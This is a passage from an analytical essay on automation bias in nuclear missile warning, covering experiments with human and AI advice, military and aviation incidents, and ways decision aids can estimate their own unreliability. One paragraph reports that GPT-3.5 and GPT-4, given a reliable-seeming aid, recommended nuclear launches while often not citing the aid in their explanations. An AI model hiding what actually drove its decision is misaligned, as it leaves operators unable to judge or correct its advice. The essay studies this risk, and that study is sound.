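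Burga reports that 68 percent of the participants had no significant relevant expertise, and a footnote to *AI-nuclear integration* says that 7 percent had expertise in nuclear security and 9 percent had a military affiliation. The participants also acted as leaders deciding whether to start a nuclear war before any attack had begun, whereas Petrov only had to assess an alarm. Reporting an attack is a much smaller step than launching one, so people might relay an aid's false alarm more readily than these results suggest.

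Burga gave the same crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each ten times per condition. In the fifth crisis, neither model launched without the aid, but with the reliable aid GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not cite the aid as a reason and described the indicators themselves as high-risk. Both models are now very old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the result suggests a risk in using one AI program to check another. If the second program sees the first one's output, it may simply follow it, and its explanation may not show the operator that it did.

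### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a larger experiment that did include human advisers, designed for 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then classified ten more aircraft within seven or ten seconds each, with some features partly or wholly hidden. After each first answer, most received advice from what they were told was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct. They also varied whether the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

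People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice, at a predicted rate of 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but not enough to recognise its limits. Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Roughly as one would hope, participants who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores.

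In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9 percent) | 143 (9.0 percent) |
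| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4 percent) | 718 (45.1 percent) |
| Adjusted probability of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3 percent | 18.2 percent |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77 percent | 52 percent |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures look low partly because Kahn and colleagues divided by all the easier trials with AI advice, including those with correct advice, where nobody could have followed wrong advice. Their adjusted estimates use only the trials with wrong advice and account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. These estimates are roughly double the original rates, with 95 percent intervals of 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians.

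Even the adjusted rates probably understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because it would sometimes have matched a participant's own wrong answer, leaving nothing to change. If participants were as accurate in these trials as during practice, cadets gave up a correct answer after wrong advice about 11 percent of the time, and civilians about 35 percent. Many of the civilians were close to guessing, so they had little reason to stick with their first answer.

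The same problem makes the figures for algorithm aversion hard to interpret. About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, should have had correct advice. If 229 of those were rejections, cadets rejected correct advice almost 90 percent of the time, which is hard to believe. More likely, the advice often agreed with the cadet's first answer, and keeping that answer was counted as a rejection. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier trials each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 trials before any selection, very close to the 516 they counted.

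Even participants who did turn down correct advice may not have distrusted the machine. Kahn and colleagues note that some may have been confident in their first answer. People also tend to give too little weight to advice from anyone. On average, they move their estimates only about 30 percent of the way towards an adviser's, according to research cited by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Suppose a cadet thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an aircraft is hostile, and the aid then identifies it as hostile. If the cadet moves 30 percent of the way from 20 percent to certainty, the new estimate is 44 percent, so the cadet will still answer "friendly" despite having taken the advice seriously.

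Ignoring the aid was also a good strategy in this experiment, because its advice was right only about half the time. Participants couldn't have known this, so the experiment shows how people treat an adviser of unknown quality. It provides little evidence about whether people reject an aid that performs better than they do.

The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 percent). For civilians the figures were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues call these conditions high and low confidence, but the adviser never gave a probability that its answer was correct. They take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a well-tested system more is a reasonable habit, since testing usually makes systems more reliable. In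 the experiment, however, the description had no connection with whether the advice was correct, so the cadets were also more open to wrong advice when the description was favorable. A missile-warning aid could easily have an impressive test record that includes no real attacks.

Participants changed their answers about as often after advice from a human as after advice from an AI. Cadets did so 6.5 percent of the time after AI advice and 6.1 percent after human advice, while the rates for civilians were 12.1 and 11.1 percent. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. The absolute rates should be treated with some caution, because the paper's summary statistics give overall rates about twice as high, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, without explaining the difference.

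Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task and took the survey in 2025 rather than 2022. The adjusted comparison accounts for practice scores but not for the three-year gap, during which many people started using AI.

### What makes people follow wrong advice

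Experts follow wrong machine advice less often than novices, but they still follow it often. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with almost 20,000 participants. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI-generated scores. When the AI's score was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. In another, by Bond and colleagues, wrong computer diagnoses of heart traces cut the accuracy of cardiology fellows from 85 to 42 percent and that of other physicians from 86 to 27 percent.

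Other studies with experts found much less automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI aid. The aid improved their performance overall, but in about 7 percent of cases they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks from their own work. Several of the studies with strong effects used online workers who had no stake in the task and a financial reason to hurry.

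The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Romeo and Conti report that telling people about possible AI errors made them check more, whereas stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. For a missile-warning crew, making the raw sensor picture easy to see would probably help more than reminding operators that they are accountable.

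People tend to check an aid's advice less when it is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias caused more errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Stein describes the same pattern in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, where experts in aviation, medicine and nuclear safety verify less and become less likely to notice when the automation fails.

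The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Time pressure did not make the pathologists accept wrong advice more often, but they relied on the aid more and the resulting errors were larger. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it. High stakes don't reliably make people more careful. In an experiment by Sato and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti review, participants monitored a signalling system that was right 70 percent of the time, and those in the high-risk condition trusted it more.

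Several experiments found that people resist wrong advice better if they commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Missile warning operators usually see the machine's alarm before they form a judgment, because the alarm prompts them to look. Committing first also leads some people to stick to a wrong answer when the machine is right.

People also follow advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's Dutch experiment on employment decisions, participants followed a low score more often when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. An operator who thinks a surprise attack is absurd may dismiss a correct alarm when tensions are low. During a crisis, the same operator may accept a false alarm because it confirms a fear.

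### Exposure to failure and the cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to respond less to true alarms when false ones are frequent. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a common reason people stop using automation. The tornado research described earlier may have measured the same effect outside the laboratory.

In Burga's experiment, the aid failed once, by giving a false alarm. The launch rate in the fifth crisis was 9.1 percent among participants who had seen this failure and 31.4 percent among those who had seen none. Burga concludes that experiencing a failure "inoculated" people against automation bias, and he recommends training operators with simulated failures. But his participants behaved just like the villagers in the story of the boy who cried wolf, and were right only because the fifth alarm was also false.

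The experiment had no crisis in which the indicators looked reassuring and the aid correctly predicted an attack, so it cannot show whether participants had learned to check the aid or to ignore it. In the earlier notation, Burga measured *s*, the share of false alarms that people reject, but not *m*, the share of true alarms they reject. If we count a decision not to launch as a rejection, *s* was 91 percent with one earlier failure and 69 percent without one. The table shows how this difference would change the operator's score, *s* / *m*, under three invented values of *m*.

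| | *s* | *m* (invented) | *s* / *m* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier failure | 69 percent | 10 percent | 6.9 |
| After a failure, if people learn to check | 91 percent | 10 percent | 9.1 |
| After a failure, if people become generally suspicious | 91 percent | 40 percent | 2.3 |

The training would look equally successful in the last two cases, but in the last one it would have made the operator much worse at telling false alarms from true ones.

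Some evidence suggests that people both rely too much on machine advice and undervalue it. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, also covered in Romeo and Conti's review, people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors than those who saw its strengths first, but they also underestimated what it could do. Domain experts adjusted their trust over time, while novices showed more automation bias.

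Losing some trust after a false alarm is sensible in peacetime, when nearly every alarm is false. But the doubt could become a habit and persist into a crisis, when an alarm is much more likely to be true. A crew might also become slower to check alarms, which would be harmful even if it eventually reached the right answer.

Cutting false alarms should weaken the cry-wolf effect, but an aid that is almost never wrong encourages automation bias. Simulated failures could keep operators alert without the harm done by real false alarms. The exercises would also need cases in which the aid is right and the operator's first impression is wrong, so that operators do not learn to distrust the aid every time. They should also include missed attacks, because a crew that has only practised spotting false alarms has no particular reason to question an aid that gives no warning.

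It is also unclear how long the lesson lasts. Burga's participants saw the failure only minutes before the test. He worries that months or years of good experience with an aid could strengthen an operator's trust until a failure no longer seems believable. Horowitz (2026) is more hopeful and suggests that growing knowledge and experience of AI may make automation bias less likely. They may be thinking of different kinds of experience. Someone who uses many AI systems will see plenty of mistakes, whereas someone who works for years with one excellent aid may see hardly any.

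### Trained crews and an attack none has seen

None of these experiments tested a serving missile-warning crew. The participants worked alone, with no written procedure and no commander waiting for an answer, while members of a real crew can talk to each other and telephone another command post. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures can direct people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would look like automation bias, but retraining the operators wouldn't fix them.

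The percentages should therefore not be used as estimates for missile warning. A 31.4 percent launch rate among students and other volunteers is almost no evidence of how likely an officer would be to confirm a false alarm. The direction of some effects is more likely to carry over, especially the tendency to check less when an aid has always been right or when checking is hard. These effects appear in several occupations and among people with years of training.

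Experience probably protects missile crews less than it protects doctors. A radiologist has seen thousands of real tumours and often learns later whether a diagnosis was correct. Missile crews see real launches when other countries test missiles, so they can become good at judging whether an object is a missile. Petrov's familiarity with American test launches helped him do this. But nobody can gain experience in recognising the start of a nuclear war, so an expert on launches may be no better at that than a novice.

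The laboratory work also concentrates on aids that raise false alarms or give wrong answers that people adopt. Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, which may be the greater long-term problem for missile warning. An aid whose main task is to identify false alarms might correctly label every alarm false for twenty years. Its crews would then have seen a perfect record, much longer than the four correct assessments that seem to have swayed Burga's participants. If an attack then came and the aid called it a false alarm, the crew's experience would give them every reason to agree.

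In the mammogram experiment, experience reduced errors of commission, but radiologists at every level of experience made similar numbers of errors of omission. Romeo and Conti also cite work by Matzen and colleagues in which people had more trouble noticing targets the AI had missed than noticing its false alarms. A crew may therefore be better at catching a false report of an attack than a wrongly dismissed real attack, and only the first kind of mistake will show up in peacetime.

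## Military and aviation crews who overrode or obeyed a warning system

No nuclear crew has received a true warning of attack, so examples of people rejecting a true warning have to come from other fields. In 1941 an American officer dismissed a radar report of the aircraft that were about to attack Pearl Harbor, and airline pilots have flown against correct collision alerts. Other crews have trusted a machine that was wrong. None of these settings is much like missile warning, but in most cases we know what the right answer was.

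### The radar report before Pearl Harbor

On the morning of 7 December 1941, two privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were running a mobile radar at Opana, on the north coast of Oahu in Hawaii. Their shift ended at seven, but their truck was late, so they kept the set on for practice. At 7:02 a very large echo appeared more than 130 miles to the north. Lockard first checked whether the set had broken down. It was working properly, and the echo came from the first wave of the Japanese attack.

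Elliott telephoned the army's information centre, where most of the staff had left at seven. The officer still there, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was a fighter pilot with almost no experience of the job. Tyler believed American B-17 bombers were due from California that morning, and he told the operators not to worry about the echo. The B-17s did arrive, in the middle of the attack. The first bombs fell shortly before eight, more than half an hour after the call. That was enough time to get gun crews to their weapons and some fighters into the air, though probably not to stop the attack.

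The radar could show that aircraft were coming but not whose they were. Tyler had to judge that himself, and he chose the explanation that would have been correct on almost any other morning. Petrov reasoned in much the same way when he doubted that the Americans would launch a surprise attack. But in Tyler's case, Washington had warned commanders in Hawaii ten days earlier that war might be close, so the peacetime odds no longer applied.

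Two pieces of information might have changed Tyler's mind. Lockard had never seen such a large echo, but apparently nobody told Tyler that it suggested more than fifty aircraft, far more than the number of bombers expected. An American destroyer had also attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance before seven, but its report was still moving up the navy's chain of command and never reached the army's centre.

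The centre was supposed to have liaison officers who could identify friendly flights, but none were on duty, and Tyler had no clear instructions for handling an unidentified formation. He broke no rule, and the army did not discipline him.

### What Aegis showed aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and the crew rejected the identification.

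The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the Aegis system tracked the airliner accurately but could not identify types of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised it as able to. The closest it came to an identification was a code from the airliner's transponder, a radio device that replies automatically to radar queries. The code was in Mode III, which both airliners and Iranian military aircraft used, so it was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one.

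The table compares what the crew reported with the ship's data tapes.

| | Crew's reports | Aegis recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type | F-14 fighter | No identification of type |
| Transponder | A Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14s | Only Mode III, code 6760 |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | 12,950 feet and climbing when the ship fired |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |

The F-14 label probably came from a machine reading that an operator attached to the wrong aircraft. As the airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, the operator selected it on a separate identification device. The device received replies from one area at a time, and that area did not move with the target. The area stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, and the device apparently picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced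 an F-14, and most of the team accepted the identification.

The reports of falling altitude are harder to explain. The petty officer who made most of them had a readout that would have shown the aircraft climbing. The officer advising Captain Will Rogers on air defence passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him, and later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new data to fit their belief.

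The crew trusted one device's reading too much and then stopped looking at a better source. This was not algorithm aversion in the usual sense, since nobody considered what Aegis showed and decided it was wrong. The displays made the mistake easier because the large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, so he depended on what people told him. The investigation recommended adding altitude to those screens and making the identification device follow its target.

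One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and called out that the contact was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, operators thought it was an airliner and their captain judged that it was no threat. Nothing in the findings suggests that Rogers heard about the assessments made on the Sides.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, while also fighting Iranian gunboats. The rules of engagement made defending his ship his first duty and did not require him to wait for an attack, but they did not oblige him to fire either. He held fire at 20 nautical miles, where he had planned to engage. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings, probably because its pilot was not listening to the distress frequency.

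The senior officers disagreed about whether better use of Aegis would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that any single error was decisive, because without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". Fogarty's view seems the most plausible, though a captain with an unidentified aircraft still closing on his ship could well have fired anyway.

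The crew's expectations also depended on which other flights they used for comparison. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one air traffic control centre in the region in one week. The aircraft that ships challenged were usually military, but an aircraft in a commercial corridor was much more likely to be an airliner. The crew gave most weight to the signs of danger, including intelligence warnings about the holiday weekend.

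The crew's version also reached the public before anyone had analysed the tapes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first account with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had described an aircraft diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet outside its normal air corridor, but it had been climbing inside the corridor. Fogarty traced one crew member's memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea. Without the recordings, the false account of a dive might have stayed in the official history. Petrov's case rests mostly on interviews, which is a reason to treat it with some caution.

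### Patriot crews who trusted a wrong classification

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air defence system wrongly trusted its classifications and shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile.

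The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The aircraft's transponder did not reply to the battery's query, probably because of a fault, and the crew took this as further evidence of a threat. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they were operating alone and could not see the wider air picture. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

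Procedure allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence at a track that met the criteria for a missile. Those criteria were too broad. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had put much less effort into teaching them to recognise false alarms. The crew were neither disobedient nor careless, and telling them to follow the rules more closely would not have helped.

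Base rates would have given the crews a reason for doubt. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, later pointed out that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very small error rate would then produce a few deadly mistakes. Iraqi aircraft, which might have carried anti-radiation missiles, did not fly at all. But Iraq did fire ballistic missiles, and Patriot crews intercepted several, so distrusting the system in general would also have been dangerous. The crews needed to know that ballistic missile warnings were more credible than anti-radiation missile warnings, although the F/A-18 case shows that ballistic missile warnings could also be wrong.

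### The false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN article by Lillis and Cohen (2026), describes a more recent mistake. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

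The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command who had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard format for an intelligence report, so it looked ordinary and gave readers little sign that its main claim came from a chatbot.

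Officials caught the error by going back to the underlying intelligence, when military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. The officials remain unnamed, and Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that CNN's story does not explain exactly how they discovered the mistake. They may have rechecked the intelligence as a matter of routine or because one person was sceptical, and these explanations would have very different implications for how safe the process is.

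One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and thought the episode had almost started a war. How close it came to war is hard to assess, because a boarding would have caused a serious dispute with China but not necessarily any fighting. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. For its account, CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to requests for comment.

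The officials could still check the original intelligence, and a ship moves slowly enough to give them time to do so. A missile warning crew may lack both advantages. How much time the officials had is not public, but it was clearly more than a few minutes. The military had no common standard for verifying AI-generated intelligence, so the second check may have depended on someone's initiative. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before.

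Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the evidence behind it.

### Collision alerts and the rule of obedience

Aviation has the best measurements of what happens when people obey or reject a warning. Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and estimates how soon they will come closest. If a collision looks possible, TCAS first alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft have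 TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

This coordination failed on the night of 1 July 2002 near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the cargo plane's crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the conflict, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The cargo plane's crew obeyed TCAS and descended too. The planes collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instruction, killing all 71 people on board.

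The Tupolev's crew went against the TCAS advisory because they were obeying a controller who seemed to have a better view of the situation. But the controller was working alone with degraded equipment. His radar updated more slowly than TCAS, and he did not know about the advisories. He also gave the crew the wrong position for the other aircraft. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so it was not clear to the crew that the advisory should take priority.

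The problem had already appeared in a near-collision in Japan in January 2001, when one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. About 100 people were injured when the aircraft swerved to avoid each other. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

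Pilots comply less reliably than the rule suggests. James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory (2007) described radar recordings of how pilots near Boston responded to instructions to climb:

- About one in eight responded as quickly and strongly as the system's designers had assumed.
- Nearly two-thirds moved in the right direction, but too slowly or too gently.
- Roughly a quarter moved in the opposite direction.

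The last group did not necessarily come close to a collision. Some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged, perhaps correctly, that the advisory was unnecessary. But a pilot can look at the wrong aircraft, and a manoeuvre against the advisory can cancel out the other crew's avoiding action. These figures cover one region and one kind of advisory, so they do not give a general rate of disobedience, but they do show that even professionals with regular training sometimes disobey a clear rule.

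### Why aviation can justify obedience

Aviation authorities did not have to take TCAS on trust. Analysts use recordings of many real encounters to build models of how aircraft approach each other, then simulate very large numbers of encounters with and without the system. They compare the results using a risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with TCAS / probability of a near-collision without it

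A ratio below 1 means that the system reduces risk. The analysts can also vary how the simulated pilots behave, to compare prompt obedience with a slow response, no response or a manoeuvre in the wrong direction. Such studies have found that TCAS reduces collision risk severalfold and works much better when pilots follow it.

Recorded encounters have also exposed faults in the system. Pilots sometimes responded the wrong way to an advisory to "adjust vertical speed", so a later version replaced it with "level off". That version also improved the logic for reversing an instruction when one crew does not comply. The designers could make these changes because they had seen both kinds of mistake many times.

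The consequences of error also favour obedience. A needless climb usually means a brief disturbance for the passengers and the controller, while ignoring a necessary one can kill everyone on two aircraft. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 advisories prevents a collision, and that a collision is a million times as harmful as a needless manoeuvre. By the earlier test for when rejecting an alarm does more good than harm, a pilot would have to reject unnecessary advisories more than about 1,000 times as readily as necessary ones. These figures are invented, but few pilots could come close to that ratio in 20 seconds at night.

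Nobody can do the same study for nuclear warning, because there are no real attacks to check the simulations against or to show whether obedience would improve the outcome. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that rule-based automation can be very reliable in predictable settings but often performs poorly in new ones. The opening of a nuclear war is less predictable than two airliners on converging paths, particularly if the attacker is trying to deceive the sensors.

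Obeying the warning system has a further benefit in aviation, because each crew's safe move depends on what the other crew does. TCAS gives both crews a shared plan, and a pilot who departs from it can ruin it, even with good judgment. Missile warning crews also need to coordinate with other command posts, but they can do this by reporting what they see and how much they doubt it, without all having to accept the computer's assessment.

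The argument about harm also applies to reporting an alarm, because a needless report does as little harm as a needless climb, but it does not apply to the decision to launch. A rule that operators must always report alarms, along with any doubts, could therefore make sense even without data from real attacks.

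## Decision aids that report their own unreliability

If operators must report their doubts along with an alarm, they need to find grounds for doubt, often within a minute or two. A decision aid could help by reporting when its output deserves little trust. This works only if the software can estimate how likely it is to be wrong and the crew can use that estimate.

### How software estimates that it may be wrong

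Most classifiers attach a score to each answer, and engineers can turn that score into a calibrated probability. They run the classifier on cases with known answers, count how often it was right at each score, and replace the score with that frequency. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, did this for a neural network that forecast rain in Australia. Its stated probabilities were off by 8.9 percentage points on average before the correction and by 0.8 points afterwards. The correction gave users a better guide to how far to trust each forecast, but the network's accuracy stayed at about 80 percent.

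Calibration holds only for cases like the ones the engineers tested. A classifier's probabilities reflect the mix of cases in its training data, as *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) explains. Suppose half the alarms in an aid's training data came from simulated attacks, and the aid now gives a 90 percent probability of attack. The evidence favours an attack by 9 to 1. In the earlier peacetime example, where only about 1 alarm in 1,000 was true, the correct probability is about 0.9 percent, while in the crisis example it is about 98 percent. Engineers can easily make this correction, but only if they know the base rate.

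Another method is to train several models separately and check whether they disagree, which can reveal problems that a single model's confidence score does not. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) found that artificially degrading brain scans raised disagreement among three models by 23 to 31 percent but barely changed one model's confidence.

Agreement is less informative, because models with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns that very similar models will report little uncertainty even when their shared answer is wrong. Models can also agree perfectly when all of them are uncertain, for example if five models each put the probability of a missile at 50 percent. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) simulated reviewers who could check only a tenth of a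 classifier's decisions. Checking the cases with the most disagreement caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than checking those where the models' averaged answer was most uncertain.

*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggests that several distinct models should vote on a warning. Voting would help against errors peculiar to one model, but not when every model receives the same false data, as the four American command posts did in November 1979.

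Software can also try to detect inputs unlike its training data and report that it cannot classify them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual methods cannot do this reliably. A program trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has the features the program uses to identify cats. In one test, they trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A common detection method scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Missile-warning software could make the same kind of mistake with an object its designers never considered. Even when detection works, an unfamiliar signal could still be a real attack, because the first use of a new weapon would also look unfamiliar.

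A program that tracks objects can also predict what should happen next and compare the prediction with what the sensors record. In *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), this comparison flagged 85 percent of the cases in which a block received a hard, unexpected shove, at a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Disagreement among models flagged 6 percent, because their input did not yet include the shove. A radar program could likewise compare each new return with a missile's predicted path, but it would need several returns, which would take some time.

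The remaining checks test the equipment and the data and do not depend on the classifier. Sensor health checks look for readings that suggest a fault. They would miss a misleading detection by a healthy sensor, like the Mount Hebo radar's in 1979, and would miss the June 1980 fault unless they also covered the communications equipment. In a crisis they could add to the danger, because under the rule that Blair reported, NORAD would have counted a sensor lost to presumed hostile action as a sign of attack.

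Each warning message could carry a verifiable label showing which sensor produced it, when, and whether it was live or a test. Shaw and colleagues propose cryptographic records like this for AI training data, and they could also be used for live warning data. Such a label would prove that a message is authentic but not that the sensor was right, and it would fail if somebody mislabeled the data at the source.

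### Calibrating "launch" and "attack"

Agahi points out that AI may be good at detecting launches yet lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. Claims about detection and claims about threat also differ in how thoroughly they can be tested.

Engineers can calibrate an aid's confidence that a missile was launched, because countries regularly test missiles and put satellites into orbit, and observers normally find out later whether a launch took place. If the aid gives each of a hundred suspected launches a 90 percent probability, about ninety should be real. The calibration applies best to single launches from familiar sites, since nobody has ever observed hundreds of missiles rising at once.

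The claim "This is an attack" cannot be tested this way, because every recorded alarm was false. Statisticians can still put an upper limit on the share of alarms that are true. If that share is *p*, the probability that *n* independent alarms are all false is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the *p* that makes this probability 5 percent. For large *n*, it is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three.

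| Comparable alarms, none of them an attack | Highest plausible share of true alarms |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |

So even 1,000 false alarms in a row could not confirm the illustrative peacetime figure of 0.1 percent. Collecting that many would take a thousand years at one serious false alarm a year. American conferences on possible threats averaged about 98 a year in 1979 and 1980, enough to reach 1,000 in about ten years, but most of them probably concerned detections that were much easier to dismiss than a display showing a massive attack.

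The bound also applies only to similar conditions. A thousand alarms in quiet years are very weak evidence about an alarm in the second week of a crisis. The first or second row of the table applies to that alarm, if there have been any comparable alarms.

A record of false alarms can show that an aid is overconfident, but it cannot confirm that any probability above zero is correct. If an aid put the probability of attack at 70 percent on five occasions and all five alarms were false, a calibrated aid would have had only a 0.24 percent chance of that result. Engineers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for an attack and 0 for none. Because every past alarm was false, an aid that always answered zero would score perfectly.

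Shaw and colleagues conclude that developers would need synthetic data, and one expert they interviewed urged great care in creating and validating it. Synthetic attacks can show whether an aid recognises the kind of attack its designers imagine, but a real attacker would have strong reason to do something different. An aid should therefore give a percentage only for the launch. A percentage for the attack would look just as precise, but it would depend mostly on a guess about the base rate.

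### Exercise data and a rating of "highest"

Past alarms give some idea of how these methods would perform, though it is easy to choose the right check once the cause is known.

| Alarm | What a classifier's self-assessment would probably have shown | What could have exposed the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | Working radar, real object | A second radar; a list of decaying space objects |
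| Test data, November 1979 | High confidence, models agree, familiar input | Origin of the data; comparison with the live sensors |
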